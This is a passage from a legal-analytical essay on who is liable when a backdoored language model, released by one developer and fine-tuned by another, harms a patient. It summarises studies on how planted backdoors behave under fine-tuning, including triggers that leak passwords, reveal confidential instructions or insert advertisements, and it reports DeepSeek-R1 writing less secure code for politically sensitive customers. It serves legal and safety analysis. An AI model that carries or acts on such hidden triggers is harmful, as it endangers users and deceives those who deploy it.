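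Much commercial fine-tuning probably resembles the τ-Bench experiment more than the coding one. A company with a few thousand medical notes and a modest budget will train lightly, because heavy training costs more and can damage the model's existing abilities. Some companies will use a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Boisvert and colleagues tried that with 500 and with 1,000 clean examples, and the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% both times.

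Other experiments fall between these extremes. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary backdoor's effectiveness fell from 100% to 70% after clean training on the task it targeted, judging whether a text is positive or negative. They also report that representative backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning.

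*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news articles, an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

### Fine-tuning can also bring a backdoor out

So far the fine-tuner has either reduced the fault or left it alone. In some experiments, clean training made it much worse.

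Hu and colleagues trained their own base models on web text containing planted material, then put them through three stages of clean training to turn them into assistants that run commands on a computer. The largest model did the hidden act in 3.8% of single tries before the clean training and in 48.7% after the supervised stage. They attribute the increase to the model learning the format of a conversation with a user during clean training, which allowed the association it had learned earlier to affect its behavior.

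These are averages over three runs, which ranged from 0% to 11.2% before and from 30.7% to 58.3% after. The effect also grew with model size, and the smallest model went only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Developers often do this kind of training themselves before release, in which case A's own training would cause the rise. But some also release the raw base model, and then B's ordinary training would turn a backdoor that hardly ever works into one that works half the time.

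The outcome can depend on which clean data the fine-tuner chooses. *All-in-One* (2026) reports fine-tuning one compromised eight-billion-parameter model on two clean public datasets. On Wikipedia text, a dormant backdoor reached 93% within 100 training steps and 95% by step 400. On programming exercises, it rose to 14% by step 200 and fell to zero by step 400. The paper does not establish what kind of data activates the backdoor.

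*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise in a hidden behaviour that needs no trigger phrase and so is not strictly a backdoor. The compromised models inserted an advertisement into 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a public set of medical questions, one model did so in 48.3% of answers and another in 43.8%. The highest rate was 65.3%, after fine-tuning on mathematics. With a general set of instructions, the rate stayed below 1%.

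They also fine-tuned clean models on the same four datasets, and these showed the advertisement in at most 0.1% of answers, so the medical questions did not cause the advertising. B could innocently fine-tune a backdoored model on such data, sell a model that misbehaves in nearly half its answers, and find nothing wrong with the data.

### Four outcomes and the word "inherited"

The experiments give four possible outcomes for a backdoor: clean fine-tuning can erase it, weaken it, leave it intact or strengthen it. To tell them apart, one compares the attack success rate of A's release with that of B's product, and both with the rate for a clean model. (After deliberate clean-up, Huang and colleagues also found cases where the old trigger set off a different act.)

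If B's training erased the backdoor, B's product has no inherited defect, and a wrong dose must have some other cause. A's release was still defective, and the backdoor may still work in another customer's product. But a finding that the backdoor was erased depends on the tests used. The 3-billion coding model scored zero with the trigger in one place and 8% with it in others, so a court should ask where the testers put the trigger and how many times they tested.

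A backdoor that survives fine-tuning intact is the closest match to contaminated valsartan. The finished product has the same fault as the model that A supplied, at about the same strength. A gains little by pointing out that B changed the weights, because B's changes did not affect the part that caused the harm.

It is hard to see why B's weakening of the backdoor should help A, even though B clearly altered the faulty part and A can point to that. Suppose A's original model performs the hidden act on every record that contains the trigger, and B's version does so on one in five. If B's version proposes the wrong dose for a patient whose record contains the trigger, A's unaltered model would have proposed it too. B's training only reduced the patient's risk. Likewise, if a tablet maker's process happened to remove four fifths of the NDMA in an ingredient, the remaining fifth would still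 have come from the ingredient. B may have to answer for selling the product, but it inherited the defect from A.

The same comparison gives a different result when B's training strengthened the backdoor. Without that training, A's model would probably not have harmed this patient, and neither would a clean model that had gone through it. The harm required both the hidden association and the training that strengthened it, so each company can truthfully say that its own contribution would have been almost harmless without the other's.

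B has the stronger argument, at least where its data were clean and its methods ordinary, because A released the model for people to fine-tune. Most people would call a drug ingredient defective if it turned into a poison under the normal heat and pressure of tablet-making, even if it had passed every test beforehand. Similarly, the low rate at release shows only that the defect had not yet appeared. A's position is stronger if B did something unusual that A had no reason to expect, and much stronger if B's own data contained the harmful behaviour, because then the defect may not be inherited at all. Deciding which of these happened in a given case requires evidence.

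Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also has to be determined separately for each product. Pills made from the same contaminated batch of valsartan all contain NDMA, but when two honest companies start from the same weights, one can end up with a backdoor that works 95% of the time and the other with one that never works, as in *All-in-One*. Tests of A's release or of another customer's product therefore cannot show whether the model the clinic used had a working backdoor.

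## When the base model is a defective component

Suppose tests show that the clinic's assistant has a working backdoor and that the model A released already had it. The patient can sue B, which sold the assistant. A is harder to hold liable because it had no dealings with the clinic and may have given the model away. Whether A must pay depends mainly on how the law treats a firm that supplied one part of someone else's product.

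### The component rule

American courts mostly start from section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1997 summary of case law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote the summary, which isn't binding until a court adopts it. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) and reported that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine behind it.

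Under Section 5, a component supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product only in two situations. In the first, the component itself was defective and that defect caused the harm. In the second, which can apply even if the component was sound, the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

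McArthur Davis worked on a line of Komatsu metal presses in a Memphis factory. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that shuts the line down when something breaks it. At the last press, a robot stood in the beam's path, so the line could run only with that curtain off. Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. His own expert criticised the line, not the press. Under section 5, Komatsu would be liable for a faulty press, but not for a sound press in a dangerous line unless it had taken a substantial part in designing the line. If A released a sound model with a safety filter and B switched the filter off, A would be in Komatsu's position.

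According to the Restatement's commentary, the rule is lenient because the supplier of a sound part would otherwise have to inspect products it had no role in developing and hire people who understood them. That reason does little to protect A when the defect is a backdoor, because A can look for one in its own model and training data without second-guessing B's product.

### Contaminated parts and unsuitable ones

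Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, writes that when an ingredient in processed food is contaminated, "there is no question that the supplier is liable", and cites an older restatement's example of raw coffee beans containing arsenic. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, lists lawsuits over a rotted plank, a brittle steel wheel and a pane of glass that was too thin. Mansfield had defended the chemical company Du Pont and wanted the law to keep protecting suppliers, but accepted that they are liable for parts they made badly.

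Mansfield's work for Du Pont concerned a jaw implant, and the leading decision on that implant is the Eighth Circuit's *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996). Du Pont made a Teflon film with many safe industrial uses, from pipe insulation to solar collectors. Vitek put the film on the surface of its implants, where it wore into particles. The implants damaged the surrounding bone and caused pain. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued Du Pont in about 280 lawsuits. Du Pont's materials were worth a few cents per implant, and each implant sold for at least $50.

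The appeal judges ruled for Du Pont, reasoning that liability depends on why the part was unsuitable. A supplier may be strictly liable if the part itself was flawed, but if a sound part was wrong for this use, the defect is in the design of the finished product and only that product's maker is liable. It did not matter that Du Pont could foresee the danger. The company had known since 1967 of the plan to use Teflon in implants, and had itself pointed to studies in which pure Teflon implants wore badly.

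The same test separates two versions of the patient's injury. If the assistant proposes a wrong dose because A's general model learned little about medicines for children, then B chose an unsuitable material, as Vitek did, and A should win. But if the assistant would otherwise propose the right dose and proposes a wrong one because a rare phrase appears in the record, the fault is in what A supplied, much as it is when coffee beans contain arsenic.

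A could try to use another of Mansfield's arguments, but it applies only to materials that the supplier made properly. He found that courts hold the supplier of a multi-purpose material responsible for its design or its warnings only when the danger accompanies most or all of its uses. A could say that its model is dangerous only in certain products, whose makers should have taken care, because a backdoor that sends out passwords does nothing in a product that writes birthday poems and has no access to passwords. But the supplier of a rotted plank is liable when somebody stands on it and falls, even though the plank would be harmless in a flower bed.

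Under the California Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.*, the component rule protects a supplier only if its material is not defective, manufacturing changes the material into a different product, and a defect in that finished product injures the user. Flavio Ramos, a foundry worker, blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from the metals, plaster and sand he worked with. The suppliers could not rely on the rule because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves had hurt him when he used them as the suppliers intended. He still had to prove that the materials were defective or that the suppliers should have warned him.

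The judges also discussed an earlier case about raw asbestos that another company had built into finished goods. That case is closer to a fine-tuned model than the foundry is, because someone processed the material before it reached the user. The judges distinguished it from the usual component case because the raw material itself had allegedly caused the injury. A backdoor that survives B's training can cause harm in the same way.

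### When the supplier helps to build the product

The second half of section 5 matters if A's model was sound when A released it, or if a court thinks so. According to the commentary quoted in *Davis*, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specially for the product, helps adapt the product to the part, or plays a substantial role in deciding which part to use. Building to the buyer's specifications does not count, nor does technical advice alone.

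A judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida has already applied section 5 to a language model, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. She also sued Google, alleging that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google later supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without. The judge held that either allegation, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer.

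That ruling decided whether the case could go forward, so the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true. Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The judge also mentioned an earlier decision that a seat maker had not participated substantially in a car merely by designing its seats with the car company. A base developer that only answers B's questions is probably safe, but one whose engineers choose B's training data and run the fine-tuning is much closer to what Garcia alleged. Such help could decide a case in which B's training activated a nearly dormant backdoor and A insists its original release was harmless.

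### The argument that A is strictly liable

Without such help, the patient has to rely on the first half of section 5, or on its European equivalent. The argument has four premises:

1. The weights are a product, or a component of one.
2. A supplied them commercially.
3. They were defective when they left A.
4. The defect caused the patient's injury.

A will contest all four points, but if they are all true, it is liable however careful it was, unless it can prove a defence the law allows.

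### Whether weights are a product

The Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and adds that other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. A file of numbers is not tangible, so it must meet the second test. In *Garcia*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in it. A Florida trial court had taken the same approach to the ride-hailing app Lyft, when a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. But a California court thought Facebook as a whole was more like a service.

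A will reply that a proposed dose is only words. American courts have long refused to apply strict liability to the content of words and pictures, including the printed materials for Dungeons & Dragons. But the patient is complaining about a malfunction rather than an idea, because an irrelevant phrase changed the number that the software produced, as a fault in a calculator might. This answer is strongest when no person reads the output, such as when an agent runs a command that sends out a user's passwords. It is weaker when a nurse reads a recommendation and decides whether to follow it, and an American court could go either way.

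EU law is clearer. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker.

A could still argue that weights alone are not a product. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) names AI systems as software but excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and weights are also an inert file until another program loads them. The comparison is weak, because source code is text that a programmer can read, whereas the assistant uses weights to compute a dose from a patient's record. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*,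 read the directive as covering AI models as well as systems. Even a court that did not accept weights alone as a product could hardly deny that they are a component of B's assistant.

### Free weights and commercial supply

A charged nothing for its model, so its best chance of escaping European liability may be the directive's exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A has to show both that the model is free and open-source and that it supplied the model non-commercially.

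It is not obvious that A's model counts as open-source software. The directive's preamble describes software whose source code is open to everyone and which anyone may use, change and pass on. A model whose developer keeps the training code and data private may not fit that description, and some licences forbid certain uses. A could argue that people need only the weights to run and adapt a model. The patient could argue that B received the finished result without the material A used to make it, which open source is supposed to provide. The directive does not mention weights, so a court will have to decide.

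Supplying software for free does not by itself make the supply non-commercial. The directive treats supply in the course of a commercial activity as commercial "whether in return for payment or free of charge," and the preamble gives free products in a sponsoring campaign as an example. Under the preamble, putting free software on an open repository also does not count as making it available on the market, unless that happens in the course of a commercial activity. This leaves open whether a company that gives its weights away for business reasons is engaged in commercial activity, which is the case that matters most.

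| How A supplies the weights | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A university posts them for research and sells nothing | Outside the directive, if the model counts as open-source |
| A company posts them free and sells access to the same model | Probably commercial |
| A company asks for personal data in return, and uses it for more than security or compatibility | Commercial |
| A company posts them free to win users or staff and earns nothing from them yet | Unclear, though the sponsoring example points towards commercial |

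Companies develop most of the well-known open-weight models, and many also sell access to them. Moonshot, for instance, supplied Kimi to Cursor under a commercial partnership, so it would have difficulty calling that supply non-commercial. It is harder to say whether the supply to Airbnb and DoorDash was commercial, because they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers of the models they used. The wording seems to base the test on the developer's activity rather than on whether a particular customer paid, so the same release could be commercial even for users who never paid.

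If the exclusion does apply, B is worse off for having chosen a university's model, because the patient can sue B but not A under the directive. The preamble says that a manufacturer that builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, while the software's own maker cannot. If B is bankrupt, as Vitek was, the patient may have to rely on a national negligence claim against A, which the exclusion does not bar.

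American law has no equivalent text. Section 5 applies to anyone in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" components, which suggests that a business can be liable for something it gives away. A will point instead to a sentence in *Garcia*, where the judge wrote that Google had not supplied a component if the plaintiff meant only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made publicly available. The judge cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label, but this did not make that company their supplier.

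That sentence probably helps A less than it seems to. According to Garcia's complaint, Google had refused to release its model to the public, so the available "technology" was apparently knowledge of how to build something like it. A firm that builds its own model from published methods has copied an idea, whereas B downloaded A's file, and most of the numbers in B's product started out as A's. Similarly, a drug company that gives a rival its active ingredient is a supplier even if it charges nothing, though it would not be one if it had only published the recipe.

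### "As is" licences

The patient never agreed to the "as is" terms on which B took the model from A. For claims under the directive, European law forbids any limit on liability to an injured person, whether by contract or by national law. American courts usually reach a similar result when a defective product physically injures someone outside the contract, because a contract binds only the people who made it. A's terms may still affect whether A or B finally bears the loss.

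A licence that forbids medical use could help A if its model was simply bad at medicine, because it would be evidence that somebody else chose to use the model there. Du Pont made the hospital where the implant's inventor worked sign a statement that it would rely on its own medical judgment, and later sent Vitek a similar one. The Eighth Circuit decided the case on the component rule rather than on those statements, which helped Du Pont mostly as evidence that somebody else had decided to put Teflon in a jaw. A ban on medical use would not help A much with a backdoor, because B could not learn from a warning about one kind of use that the model has a hidden fault in every kind. According to the directive's preamble, warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

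### Defective when it left A

Lawyers often test for a badly made item by comparing it with others from the same production line. A cracked bottle, for example, is defective because the other bottles have no cracks. That test fails for model weights because every copy of A's release has the same backdoor. The trial judge in the implant litigation used this test and concluded that the Teflon was not defective because it was the same as all other Teflon. The appeal judges said this was the wrong test for a complaint about a whole product line.

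A better test compares the model with what its maker meant to produce. If an outsider poisoned the data, every released copy departs from A's design. Oddly, if A planted the backdoor itself, there is no departure, because A produced the model it intended. The patient would then have to argue that the design itself was defective, which in many American states means showing that a safer design was feasible. That should not be difficult, because the safer design is the same model without the backdoor.

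The directive avoids this puzzle because its test is whether a product gives the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A would have a good defence if the patient had been harmed by an ordinary mistake, since all language models make mistakes and nobody is entitled to expect perfection from one. But accepting that an assistant is sometimes wrong about doses does not mean accepting one that becomes wrong whenever an unrelated phrase is present. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm.

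Identical copies also make it easier for patients to prove a defect. Under the preamble, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Proof that one copy of A's release is defective could therefore serve for all copies. It would not extend to every product built on that release, because fine-tuning may have erased the backdoor in some.

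### The cause of the injury

Even if the release was defective, A can argue that B's choices caused the harm. The directive gives a component maker a defence if the finished product's defect is due to that product's design or to instructions from the product's maker. This defence is close to the Teflon rule, and it would protect A if B had connected a sound model to the wrong medical records. It does not cover a fault that was in the model before B chose it.

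Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is liable. If it does not, the customer's changes must be the cause. They also say that when a base model behaves well under standard test conditions, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. This is sensible for most faults, but a backdoored model behaves well under standard conditions because the trigger is absent. The original model would therefore pass, and an innocent customer would be blamed. For a backdoor, the comparison works only if the testers use the trigger on both models.

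### When an outsider poisoned the data

A's most sympathetic defence is that it was a victim too. If a stranger hid harmful examples on web pages that A later collected, A may argue that the stranger's crime caused the injury and that the law should not make one victim compensate another.

An intervening cause is an act by someone else that comes after the defendant's and changes the outcome. The poisoning was not an intervening cause, because it came before A's release and made that release defective. Baxter could also blame whoever adulterated its heparin, but a judge still held that the drug was defective. The directive excuses a manufacturer that never put the product on the market, and its preamble mentions products that leave the manufacturing process against the maker's will. That could cover weights that a thief leaked, but not a poisoned model that A chose to publish.

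An attacker may commit a second crime after the release by slipping the trigger into a patient's record. This crime comes between the release and the injury, but it does not reduce A's liability in Europe, where the maker of a defective product is fully liable to the injured person under the directive even if a third party contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. American courts usually ask whether the later crime was foreseeable. A can argue that it could not foresee the use of a trigger it knew nothing about. The patient can answer that A only had to foresee attacks of this general kind, which researchers had described in detail.

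A has a better argument in the directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Under the preamble, whether a defect was discoverable depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what A knew. A would have to prove that no available method could have found the backdoor, which is difficult.

There are two ways to understand what A must have been unable to discover. If it means the general danger, A loses, because poisoned training data was a familiar problem well before any release that the new law covers. If it means this particular backdoor, A has a reasonable case, since testers without the trigger may see nothing and nobody can interpret the weights. The directive refers to "the defectiveness that caused the damage", which fits the second reading better. But A also had the training data, which contained the planted examples. A court could fairly ask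 whether searching the data would have revealed those examples, even if no test of the finished model could have revealed the backdoor.

How A supplies the model affects the period that counts. The defence depends on what people could discover when the product reached the market or while it was still within the maker's control, and the directive treats a maker that can supply updates as still in control. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it, so it may lose the defence once researchers find a way to detect such backdoors. A company that publishes weights cannot alter the copy on B's computers, but it can publish a corrected version, and a patient would argue that this also counts as being able to supply an update.

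There is a practical reason to hold A responsible for poisoned data. Fischer uses the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can discover and correct a danger at the lowest cost. A chooses the sources, can filter them once for every later user, and is often the only company that can see them. If 1,000 firms build on the release, it would be wasteful for each to repeat a search that A could have made once, even if A gave them the data. Fischer also discusses cases where one company can best detect a danger and another can best guard against it, so A's advantage does not excuse B from taking its own precautions.

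### DeepSeek-R1 and faults that nobody intended

All of this assumes that somebody planted the backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a fault that may have arisen without anyone planting it. The security firm tested the public weights of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the instructions by saying whom the code was for or where the customer was. With 121 such variations and five attempts at each prompt, it collected 30,250 responses. Another language model scored the code for security, and identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 responses that a person had also scored.

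DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions included no added context, and 27.2% of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its written reasoning and then declined to give it.

The true effect for Tibet could be smaller than the published one. Each variation received 250 responses, so the 27.2% figure represents 68 of them, and chance alone could move it by five or six percentage points either way. It is also one example out of 121. The whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, however, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, including Falun Gong and Uyghurs.

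CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to be sure. DeepSeek may have caused the behavior deliberately, an employee may have caused it secretly, or it may be a side effect that nobody noticed.

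For strict liability it should not matter which of these is true. The customer in Tibet gets the same code in all three cases, and neither section 5 nor the directive makes liability depend on the maker's intent. Zhejiang Huahai's valsartan was unsafe even though the company did not intend it to contain a carcinogen. Intent does matter for other claims, such as fraud, and for the punitive damages that American juries can award. Requiring proof that someone planted the fault would also reward developers for keeping poor training records, because gaps in the records would make this harder to prove.

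But a defect is harder to prove when nobody planted it. With a planted backdoor, the patient can point to a behaviour that should not be in the model at all. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, writes some insecure code for everyone, as do its competitors. If another model wrote vulnerable code 28% of the time for every customer, a court might well call it mediocre rather than defective, since the directive says that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. DeepSeek could then argue that its slightly lower rate of 27.2% in Tibet is not a defect either.

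The best answer is that a buyer can discover a uniform rate of 28% and plan for it. A buyer who tests DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary requests will measure something like 19% and rely on that, with no reason to expect a place name to change it. People can't expect a product to be free of mistakes, but they are entitled to expect that irrelevant words won't make it less safe. This argument is reasonable, but a judge could decide that an eight-point difference is ordinary variation in an imperfect tool. Mansfield's rule would matter more here than it does for a planted backdoor, because DeepSeek could say that it built the model as intended and that the danger arises only in a few uses.

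Causation is also harder to prove. If the two rates are right, about 8 of every 27 vulnerable programs written for the Tibetan customer are due to the added words, and the other 19 would have been vulnerable anyway. The chance that the political association caused the flaw in any one program is about 30%, below the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts normally require. A planted backdoor leaves much less doubt if its false triggering rate is near zero, meaning that the model almost never does the hidden act without the trigger.

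## When the fine-tuner becomes the manufacturer

The patient will probably sue B before A, because B sold the assistant and is easier to find. B will argue that it only adjusted somebody else's model. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, how much that argument helps B depends on why B counts as a manufacturer. B may have made a finished product that contains A's model, or it may have substantially modified A's product. B can be liable for the whole model in either case, but only a modifier can escape liability for the parts it didn't change.

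### Making a product and modifying one

Under Article 8(1) of the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the damage it causes. That includes damage from a defective component, if the manufacturer built the component in or agreed to let someone else do so. Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has one made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. B built the assistant, chose A's model for it, and sells it under its own name, so B clearly qualifies as a manufacturer. If the model has a backdoor, B is liable to the patient much as if it had trained the model itself.

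The definition of a manufacturer also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, so if clinic C downloaded A's weights and fine-tuned them for its own wards, C would be in B's position.

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer. The preamble discusses this rule alongside refurbishment and repair, which explains why Article 11(1)(g) exempts a modifier from liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect.

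Suppose a shop buys used bicycles, fits them with electric motors and sells them. A handlebar snaps because of a flaw in the original casting. The shop can avoid liability by proving that the motor did not affect the handlebar. If the shop had instead bought handlebars and frames and built its own bicycles, it would be liable for the same flaw, because the exemption applies only to modifiers under Article 8(2).

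B could argue that it sells a modified version of A's model and so belongs with the first shop. That argument is weak for the assistant, which has its own screens, its own connection to patient records and a purpose A's model never had. It is stronger if B only uploads the fine-tuned weights for other developers to use, because B's product is then the same kind of thing as A's. The patient could still argue that B developed a new model, or that B put its own name on it. The directive does not settle what happens when a firm both modifies a product and brands it. A court may consider what the label implies about who made the product, because few commercial refurbishers could use the exemption if a new label always removed it. People can see who made the base when a release is called "A's model, adapted by B". The name Composer 2 did not identify its base, and Cursor's users had to work out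 for themselves that it was Kimi.

### What makes a modification substantial

Article 4(18) sends a court first to the rules on product safety. If those rules set a threshold for a substantial modification, it applies. If they don't, the modification must meet two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
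2. It makes the product riskier, or dangerous in a new or different way.

The preamble is looser because it joins similar conditions with "or", so a change in the product's risk profile alone would be enough. The article is the operative text and should prevail if the two conflict.

B's work probably meets the second condition, because B's assistant shows doses to nurses, which a model that writes letters and answers questions does not usually do. The first condition is harder because A published its weights for people to adapt. If A's risk assessment mentioned medical products, B can argue that A foresaw the change. Oddly, this means that the more uses A lists, the fewer of its customers count as substantial modifiers. A court could reasonably want more than a general remark that customers may fine-tune the model.

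Neither condition depends on how much training the fine-tuner does. A few hundred updates can give a model a new purpose, while a very long run on more of the kind of text it was already trained on might not.

The words "outside the manufacturer's control" also pose a problem. Article 4(5) defines control to include modifications by a third party that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model. Read literally, this puts every licensed fine-tune within A's control, so B would never be a modifier under Article 8(2). A would also lose the defence that the defect arose after release, which is unavailable when a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control caused the defect.

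That would be a heavy burden for a company that has never heard of B. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not forbidding it. A licence goes further, but it gives permission to everyone, and a court would probably look for more specific approval. If B instead fine-tunes through a paid service on A's servers, A carries out the training itself and would find it hard to deny that it had control.

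### Which part of a model did B leave alone?

The exemption for unaffected parts is much harder to apply to a model than to a bicycle, because a backdoor is a behaviour that comes from many weights together, and nobody can locate it in a specific part.

"Part" could refer to the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning shifts most of them slightly, so on this reading B affected everything and can never use the exemption. A firm that trained only a small set of added weights could always use it. The two firms might sell assistants that behave identically, and it makes little sense for a patient's claim to depend on which training method the seller chose.

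A better reading is based on the model's behaviour. If the backdoor works as often in B's model as it did in A's, B's training did not affect it and B should be exempt as a modifier. If B's training turned a nearly dormant backdoor into one that works half the time, B plainly affected it. If B's training weakened the backdoor, B also affected it and, read literally, the law denies B the exemption, even though B would have kept it by training less and leaving patients in more danger. A court can avoid this result by asking whether the modification contributed to the defect, which also fits the preamble's stated aim of apportioning risk fairly.

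B must prove all this, which requires testing both models with the trigger. But if B sold the finished assistant, the argument about parts is irrelevant, because B is liable for the component whether or not its training affected the backdoor.

### The AI Act's one-third line

The EU AI Act has a separate test for when a fine-tuner takes on the regulatory duties of a model provider, but it does not say how much modification is enough. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) took the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission treats a change as significant, as an indicative criterion, if the modifier's training used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used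 to train the original model.

If A used 3×10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. Suppose B's fine-tuning used 2×10^21, about 0.07% of A's total. B would have to repeat the whole run 500 times to reach the threshold. B's run is an ordinary size for fine-tuning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

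The threshold depends on A's total compute because compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training examples. B trains the same model as A, so a third of the compute means roughly a third of the data. If A trained on 15 trillion words, B would have to train on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The run in the example corresponds to about 10 billion words, which is far more than a few thousand medical notes.

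If B doesn't know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace A's total with a fixed number, which depends on whether the base is a model with systemic risk.

| What B knows about the base model | Where the line falls | B's 2×10^21 operations as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| A used 3×10^24 operations | 10^24 | 0.2% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3×10^22 | 6% |
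| Compute unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3×10^24 | 0.06% |

Not knowing A's total can therefore change the result. A firm that spent 5×10^22 operations on the same base model would be well below the threshold if A had published the total, and above it if A had not.

The European Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first, but Composer 2 may be one. Cursor says the base supplied only about a quarter of the computing work, so Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much as the base did, or about nine times the threshold. It is less certain that the Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply, because a model that only writes code may be too narrow to count as one. Hacker and Holweg report that the EU's AI Office leaned towards that view in its preliminary approach. They disagree because code runs in everything from hospitals to banks.

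For inherited backdoors, the one-third line picks out the wrong firms. In the fine-tuning experiments, heavy training on clean data removed most of a backdoor's effect, while light training sometimes removed almost none. The firms that train most are the most likely to cross the line, but they may also be the most likely to have weakened the backdoor they inherited. A firm can also activate a dormant backdoor with very little training. This is a reason not to use the line for compensation claims, but it isn't a fault in the guidelines, since nobody designed the line with backdoors in mind.

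Even a fine-tuner that becomes the manufacturer has limited duties. It must document its changes and the new data it used, and have a copyright policy for that data, but it does not have to document A's training. If the base is a model with systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also assess and reduce such risks in the modified model.

A defendant may still cite the line in court to argue that 0.07% cannot be a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act. They are therefore unlikely to count as the product safety rules that the directive's definition refers to, so B's small run could still be a substantial modification under the directive.

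The AI Act's own definition for high-risk systems is a stronger candidate. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, retraining such a system is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Suppose B's assistant is high-risk and a hospital group retrains it on its own records. If B planned for such retraining, the group has not substantially modified the assistant. Otherwise, the group may become the provider, and B must tell it about the assistant's known limitations and failure modes, which would not include a backdoor B has never discovered.

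### Changes since July 2025

The one-third threshold still applied in 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives it as current in April, and the main amendment to the AI Act since then, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendment delays the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The law firm's account mentions no new test for modifications. It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025.

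Enforcement has begun, however. The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Act's compute threshold may also change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted it updated and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the threshold for systemic risk rises, the threshold for a fine-tuner who doesn't know how much compute went into a systemic-risk base model would presumably rise too.

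### Two proposals for a better test

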